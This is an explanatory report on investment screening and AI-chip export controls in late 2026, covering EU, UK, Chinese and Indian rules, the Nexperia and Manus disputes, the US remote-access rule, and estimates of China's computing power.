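Regulation 2026/1386 requires every EU member state to have a system for screening foreign investment, which was optional under the 2019 regulation it replaces. Negotiators agreed on the text on 11 December 2025, and the European Parliament adopted it on 19 May 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 8 June, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). It entered into force on 16 July. Member states have until 17 January 2028 to bring their own rules into line, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

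The duty to screen investments will make little difference, because all 27 members already had a screening system when the regulation passed. Cyprus was the last, in April 2026. Barth, Kemp and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, think the bigger change is a ban on closing deals in certain sensitive sectors before the government has approved them.

| | 2019 regulation | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
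| Must every member state screen? | No | Yes |
| Must buyers in the most sensitive sectors wait for approval? | Depends on national law | Yes |
| Does it cover a non-EU investor who buys through an EU subsidiary? | Normally not | Yes |
| Can governments review completed deals that nobody notified? | Depends on national law | Yes, for at least 15 months |
| Who makes the final decision? | The member state | The member state |

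Every EU country must, at a minimum, screen foreign investment in semiconductors and quantum technology. The requirement for AI is narrower. JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, which summarises the text before its formal adoption, says it focuses on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. A foreign takeover of a company that builds large models and supplies an army would probably need approval in any EU country. A takeover of a start-up that uses AI to plan delivery routes would probably need approval only if national law went beyond the minimum, as the regulation allows.

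The new rule on subsidiaries closes a gap that was easy to use. If an American or Chinese group bought a Dutch chip designer through its own company in Luxembourg, the 2019 regulation usually treated this as an investment within the EU. BCLP's *EU formally adopts revised FDI Screening Regulation* explains that governments must now look at the ultimate investor. The new regulation also limits which cases governments must report to each other. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) says the aim is to pass on only high-risk cases.

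In March 2026 the Commission also proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which, if adopted, would add an EU-level review for some high-value investments, according to Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* (2026). This would go further than the regulation the member states have just adopted, because they have so far kept the final decision on screening for themselves.

### Britain redraws its list

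Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of deals in 17 sensitive areas. On 12 March 2026, ministers announced that they would revise the list. They had already held a consultation in which they tried to narrow it where possible and widen it where necessary, they told the UK Parliament in *Updates to the National Security and Investment Act* (2026).

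Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* (2026) reports that semiconductors, critical minerals and water will become separate categories under the Act. Only water is entirely new. The advanced materials category already covered semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Howard Kennedy's *Reforms to national security and investment regime announced*, so chip companies should get a clearer definition more than a new obligation. Akin's *UK Expands NSIA Mandatory Regime to Cover Water Sector* (2026) reports that the government also decided to narrow the AI category in response to comments from business.

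The government must pass secondary legislation before any of these changes take effect. This was expected later in the year, according to Skadden's *UK Proposes Updates to Scope of National Security and Investment Act Regime* (2026), and the original categories apply until then.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker that Britain ordered to sell most of its Welsh factory in 2022, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the American Entity List since December 2024. Minutes that a Dutch court later released show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid restrictions itself. On 29 September the American affiliates rule extended the Entity List to subsidiaries such as Nexperia.

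The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under a 1952 law on the supply of goods in emergencies. This gave him the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, but not ownership of it. He said that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied that the United States had prompted him to intervene.

Nexperia's European managers had separately gone to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with disputes inside companies. In October the court suspended Zhang and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares under independent administration.

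China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and other manufacturers searched for substitutes, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the block after Trump and Xi met in Busan. On 19 November, seven weeks after his intervention, Karremans suspended his order as a "show of goodwill".

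Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. On 11 February 2026 the court kept them in place and ordered an investigation into how the company had been run. It saw indications that Zhang, "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. Zhang was apparently preparing for the American restrictions, so American pressure may have helped to cause the crisis even if the Dutch minister acted on his own evidence.

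Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit have worked against each other since then. The unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters accused the unit of ignoring its instructions. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang for damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

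On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber placed further restrictions on Wingtech and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the state-owned Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

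The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech, its Chinese owner, claims they proposed separating the Chinese operations. Wingtech could still lose control of Nexperia permanently, a year after the Dutch government suspended its order concerning the company.

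### China's shorter list and its security reviews

China publishes a "negative list" of the sectors in which it restricts or forbids foreign investment. The national list had 63 entries in 2017, 31 in 2021 and 29 in the 2024 edition, which removed the last manufacturing entries. Foreigners can own a chip factory outright, as Samsung does in Xi'an. Internet services are less open, although in 2024 China began to let foreigners fully own data centres in a few pilot areas, including parts of Beijing and Shanghai.

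The length of the list is a poor guide to how open China is to foreign buyers of technology companies, because separate rules in force since January 2021 let the government review any foreign purchase that might harm national security, whatever the sector. Foreign investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a company in fields such as important information technology or key technologies. The office that carries out these reviews is based at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which also decides on imports of Nvidia chips.

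### Meta's purchase of Manus

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind the AI agent Manus, began in China in 2022. Manus carries out tasks such as market research. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* (2026) points out that Meta's purchase of Manus was formally an American company buying a Singaporean one, but China claimed authority over the deal. Its Commerce Ministry announced an assessment on 8 January 2026, and in March the authorities restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to cancel it.

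Zhou (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026) believes this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the announcement in a single sentence, without reasons. Other founders therefore cannot tell whether the deciding factor was the nationality of Manus's founders, where the engineers developed the technology, or something else. The US Treasury had reportedly looked into Manus too, so neither government had accepted that the company's move to Singapore settled the matter.

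Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. A person familiar with Beijing's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind, and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a way to gain leverage before Trump's summit with Xi. The companies nevertheless unwound the deal, and *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the purchase.

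China had no authority over Meta's head office in California or over Nexperia's head office, but it had power over people or goods that each company needed. In the Meta dispute it had power over the founders, and in the Nexperia dispute it could stop shipments from the company's factory.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. The companies included the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. Regulators also did not want TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

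NDRC spokesman Li Chao denied the report, saying the agency had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment", according to Deng in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*. Both accounts can be true, because requiring companies to ask for approval is not a general ban. But the report relies on unnamed sources and China has published no such rule, so investors cannot check whether the requirement exists.

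China has also made it harder for companies to move their legal home abroad. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how China's securities regulator has tightened its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which a foreign parent holds a mainly Chinese business. Many Chinese start-ups have used these structures to raise money from foreign investors.

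### India loosens its 2020 rule

In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for every investment from countries that share a land border with it. The government said it wanted to prevent cheap takeovers during the pandemic, but the main target was China. The rule, known as Press Note 3, also affected global funds in which Chinese investors had only a small share, and about 600 applications piled up.

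India's cabinet agreed on 10 March 2026 to ease the rule, and the industry department issued the details five days later in Press Note 2 (Nandi, 2026, *DPIIT amends 'Press Note 3' to ease FDI norms for border countries*). An investor from a country that does not border India no longer needs approval if owners from bordering countries hold no more than 10 per cent of it and do not control it. The Indian company that receives the money has to report the details of the investment.

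Suppose Chinese investors have supplied 6 per cent of the money in an American venture fund. The fund can now buy shares in an Indian AI start-up without government approval, as long as it meets the ordinary rules for the sector. A Chinese company that wants to buy 6 per cent of the same start-up directly still needs approval. Telegraph India's *India eases FDI rules under Press Note 3* reports that an Indian official confirmed the old restrictions on investors from countries that border India remain.

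Chinese manufacturers also benefited, because the Indian government promised to decide within 60 days on investment applications in certain industries, including electronic components, the silicon wafers used in solar cells and chips, and rare-earth magnets. India's annual economic survey argued in 2024 that Chinese investment would help the country export more. The Indian Express' *Changes in India's FDI policy for Land Bordering Countries, including China* links the policy change to that argument and to an effort to improve relations with China.

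By 20 August 2026 India had attracted 29 projects worth 48.96 billion rupees (roughly $500 million) under the 10 per cent rule, some of them in AI and data centres, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Attracts ₹4,896 Crore FDI In 29 Projects* (2026). Some of this investment may already have been in the backlog, so the total does not show how much the rule change attracted. In October the government was considering simpler paperwork for the same investors, according to Dey's *Govt likely to further ease PN2 norms to attract investments* (2026), but had not yet adopted any further change.

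## Controls tighten again in late 2026

The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, while India was easing its investment rules. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that restricts this. A week later BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore company it had investigated over possible export violations, to the Entity List. In early December congressional leaders reportedly agreed to include three stricter chip bills in the annual defence act.

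### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

BIS dated its announcement 15 November, filed the rule the next day and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Suppliers need a licence to send these to a data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies are based, or have their ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries.

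The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. WilmerHale points out that there is no exception for those that American companies operate.

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it normally refuses to license direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Japan than of buying them. But Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what will count for or against an application.

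### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in chips is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can give Chinese companies access to up to 757 of these chips without triggering the requirement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to about 750. For the faster B200, at 36,000 TPP, the limit is 333 chips.

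Suppose a data centre in Norway has 5,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 700 chips total 11,082,400 TPP (700 × 15,832), which is below the limit. A data centre of the same size in Finland rents 800 to a Chinese developer, or 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the limit. Nvidia now needs a licence to send the Finnish data centre more H200s, even if the operator wants them for its European customers.

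If the Finnish operator moved 400 of the 800 chips to a second site, each site would give the Chinese developer only 6,332,800 TPP. BIS would still add up the access at both sites if they shared resources and balanced their workloads "as a unified whole".

It is less clear whether BIS combines the chips of two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 each. WilmerHale's description suggests that it does, while Katten advises operators to track computing power separately for each customer group.

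A deal below 12 million TPP may still need a licence. BIS also stated that an older provision already requires one if a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre rents 600 of its 1,000 H200s to one Chinese company, that is only 9,499,200 TPP, but it is 60 per cent of the total. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the older provision "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where such a company receives the chips itself. BIS told companies that had broken the provision to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable".

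The new limit still allows substantial AI work. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H200s would take about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. They would need more than ten years for 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models. A Chinese company could apparently also rent up to 757 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Chips divided this way would be of little use for training one large model, but they could run finished models for many users.

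### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

Before shipping, a supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

The checks must cover more than the direct customer. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H200s to train a model for a company in Beijing, the chips' computing power counts towards the limit even though the start-up has no Chinese owner.

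Data centres also have obligations after chips are delivered. An operator that first serves only European customers and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP needs permission for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this obligation.

Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but has received no answer by that date.

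The regulation exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese shopping site could rent 2,000 H200s in Norway to choose which products to show each visitor, provided the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. If the site also used the chips to write product descriptions, the exemption would not apply. Katten found that the exemption contradicts the regulation's introduction, which says that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

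### Licences for five more countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". About 45 countries now face this requirement, according to Legal 500. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators.

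A Thai university that wants 16 H200s for its own research will therefore generally need a licence, while an American cloud company can import thousands of them into Malaysia without one. The exporter must send BIS a monthly report on the companies involved, the product, the quantity and the TPP. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, although the 12 million TPP limit applies to both.

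BIS can add more countries. It is also pursuing penalties, such as import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule also tightened the foundry controls of January 2025. A foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count to show that a chip is unrestricted if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in one of the five countries or in a country that already raised security concerns. Instead, BIS must approve the designer, or the designer must qualify as authorised. Designers in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for them.

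### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover rented computing power because the customer received no goods, software or technology. The new rule gets around that advice by regulating the hardware. When a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips.

This approach has a reasonable legal basis, because American chips remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations after they leave the United States. That basis is weaker when a data centre keeps serving an existing Chinese customer, since neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the data centre's operator would be violating.

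The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, would remove much of this doubt. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.

### Megaspeed and the dispute between Treasury and Commerce

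Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, which BIS's old advice allowed. American officials suspected that it had also sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

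*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a less favourable account from the New York Times. Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia was looking into whether chips had then left Malaysia.

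The case became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when The Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear China. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. These events drew attention to how the government had handled the Megaspeed investigation, though they do not establish that Jensen Huang influenced it.

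Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On 16 November, Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it."

BIS announced the remote-access rule the same day and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule. Four days later Bessent defended the existing limits on Nvidia's older chips as sufficient, so the division was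 not simply between supporters and opponents of tighter controls.

The midterm elections on 3 November had added to the pressure. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and promised to investigate the administration's chip policy after taking control in January. But the elections and the scandal explain the rule's timing better than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a long-expected rule. About a week before the release, a House committee chairman had revealed that the White House wanted limits on remote access in one of the chip bills.

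John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell Megaspeed any goods covered by American export controls, but Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier. The listing does not recover any chips that Megaspeed already has or may have passed on.

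China objected to the remote-access rule as well as to the spying allegations. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said it went against the understanding between the two countries and that China would take necessary measures.

### Three bills in the defence act

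Congress passes a defence act every year, so lawmakers often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried this with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before manufacturers could send them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final act. The administration then put a weaker version of the idea into the supply conditions of its H200 rule.

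The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill contained three other chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** is a new bill that Banks sponsors with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated text would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland later described a ban of at least 18 months on chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The ban she describes would not cover the H200. The administration already refuses to allow Blackwell sales to China, so such a ban would mainly stop it from reversing that policy. The bill's provisions on remote access could give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis.

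The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia software that can report the location of its processors. The announcement weakens the argument that tracking might not be feasible, but it does not show that the software would work if a smuggler tried to disable it.

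**The MATCH Act** covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose American controls on sales by those countries' companies. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, which could have reduced production at existing plants because chip factories depend on regular maintenance. The revised text would allow servicing with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

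China has repeatedly denounced all three bills as attempts to use trade and technology as weapons.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence act. Eastland's anonymous sources said that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Scott then chaired a hearing at which Banks questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

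| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit of 12 million TPP on remote access | In force since 19 November as a BIS rule |
| Licence requirement for the five countries | In force since 19 November as a BIS rule |
| Entity List entry for Megaspeed | Added on 23 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not law; the House has passed it |
| GAIN AI Act | Not law; negotiators dropped it in 2025 |
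| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts | Not law; leaders have reportedly agreed to put them in the defence act |

BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027 and can amend it at any time. The three bills will become law only if negotiators keep them in the final text of the defence act, both chambers pass it, and Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, but the White House often asks for changes at this stage, and Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills by mid-November. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse.

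## What tightening and loosening have achieved

Supporters of the chip bills in Congress argue that denying American chips to Chinese AI companies slows their progress. Nvidia and its allies reply that Chinese companies that buy American chips stay dependent on them and help pay for American research, while a ban speeds up the development of Chinese replacements. Testing either claim requires knowing how much computing power China has and where it comes from.

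### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the most detailed public count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in April 2026. The count converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
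| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025 it ran a simulation with randomly drawn assumptions, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median was 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. The range for the total adds the four rows' low ends together and their high ends together, so it is too wide for a 90 per cent range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

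ChinaTalk then approached the question from the demand side, in a second article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It estimated that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. If deployed chips work 55 per cent of the time, that takes 431,000. Training needs another 128,000 or so, for a total of about 558,000. The newsletter then assumed that only a fifth of all China's AI chips are in use at once:

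558,000 / 0.20 = 2.79 million

If 10 per cent of the chips are in use, the estimate is 5.6 million; if 30 per cent are, it is 1.9 million. The close match with the first count is weak confirmation because it depends on a guess about how many chips are idle.

Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total of Chinese-made, imported, smuggled and rented chips at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

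ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to put the rented share of China's computing power at about a fifth in November. The share is a third for computing power in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. The rented clusters come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than in April, so the share is lower mainly because the estimate of China's total is higher. Nearly all the overseas capacity that researchers have linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

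Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk's central estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough to power roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and cooling.

Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in exports to China. China counts imports by where they were made, while Taiwan counts exports by where it sends them, so the gap shows that servers travel through other countries, which is legal for ordinary models. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, so the researchers infer that many contain AI chips. The price is good evidence that these are AI servers, but it does not show which chips were in them or how many were restricted.

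### Huawei's output and quality

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if Huawei reached the top of Epoch AI's range and Nvidia the bottom. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, runs at about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

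Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, assuming Huawei would make two million chips. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will have about 13 per cent of the world market for high-end AI chips, but Chinese chips are slower on average, so their share of the world's computing power is smaller.

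Epoch AI based its figure on the supply of memory, which limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Chinese companies had bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

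Officials have underestimated Huawei before. Kessler of BIS forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. Many of those chips contained foreign parts, including processor dies from TSMC, so Kessler's forecast may have been closer to what Huawei could make with Chinese suppliers alone.

### Has denial slowed Chinese AI?

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, according to the Institute for Progress, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold a year, a sixteenfold gap would equal two years of growth, which is longer than the measured lag. Either computing power therefore matters less than supporters of denying it to China claim,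 or Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours stricter controls, attributes their progress to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their success. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese companies had concentrated on efficient models and practical uses, partly because they lacked computing power and capital and partly because their government wanted them to. A contributor to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls the shortage of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

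The evidence that the shortage is real is stronger than the evidence for how much it has held back Chinese models. Chinese companies pay high prices for H200 servers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train a model on Huawei's. Tom's Hardware also reports that, in the leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, he expects the shortage of Huawei chips to last about three years. But DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and a founder speaking to investors might have reasons to blame a shortage.

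The remote-access rule of November 2026 may provide a better test. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's supply for advanced training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. About half of the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how much BIS will stop. For example, the rule exempts recommender systems, and the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, which could claim the exemption for part of its use. The model measures delays in computing power, and the delay in what Chinese AI models can do may be shorter.

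Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to chips. The article appeared eight days after the rule took effect, and existing data centres have until February to get licences, so one reported delay is weak evidence of the rule's eventual effect.

Loosening has hardly been tested, because Beijing let in so few H200s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that sales up to the American volume limit would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 level.

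Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note published in December 2026, compares two policies. If Washington let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the United States would have seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027 and three to five times as much in 2030. If it enforced strict controls and withdrew the H200 licences, the lead would be twelvefold in 2027 and between fivefold and seventeenfold in 2030. The lower figures for 2030 assume that China greatly expands its own chip production. The 2030 lead therefore depends heavily on how many chips China makes, and it could be fivefold under either policy.

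### Do sales keep China dependent?

If American sales keep China dependent on American chips, foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market should hold up better when Washington allows sales. Several research firms track that share, but they define the market differently.

| Research firm | What it measures | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2025 | Foreign share of AI servers | 63% | 42% (forecast) | |
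| TrendForce, September 2026 | Foreign share of AI servers | | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| IDC | Foreign share of servers with AI accelerators | | About 59% | |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share | 66% | 40% | 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Foreign share of high-end AI chips | | | Just over 10% (forecast) |

The Korea Times reported TrendForce's forecast that foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34 to 21 per cent, and SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025) gives TrendForce's older series. IDC's figure follows from the 41 per cent share that Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives for Chinese suppliers. The firms cannot all be measuring the same market, since Nvidia could not have had 40 per cent of a market in which all foreign suppliers together had 34 per cent. But each series that covers more than one year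 shows a steep fall.

Washington's decisions to allow H20 sales in August 2025 and H200 sales in January 2026 did not stop the foreign share from falling, because Beijing discouraged or limited the purchases. Defenders of sales can answer that the earlier bans had already convinced Beijing that it needed its own chips. The leaked DeepSeek transcript supports them on this point, since Liang argues in it that free access to Nvidia chips would make Chinese substitutes much harder to sell.

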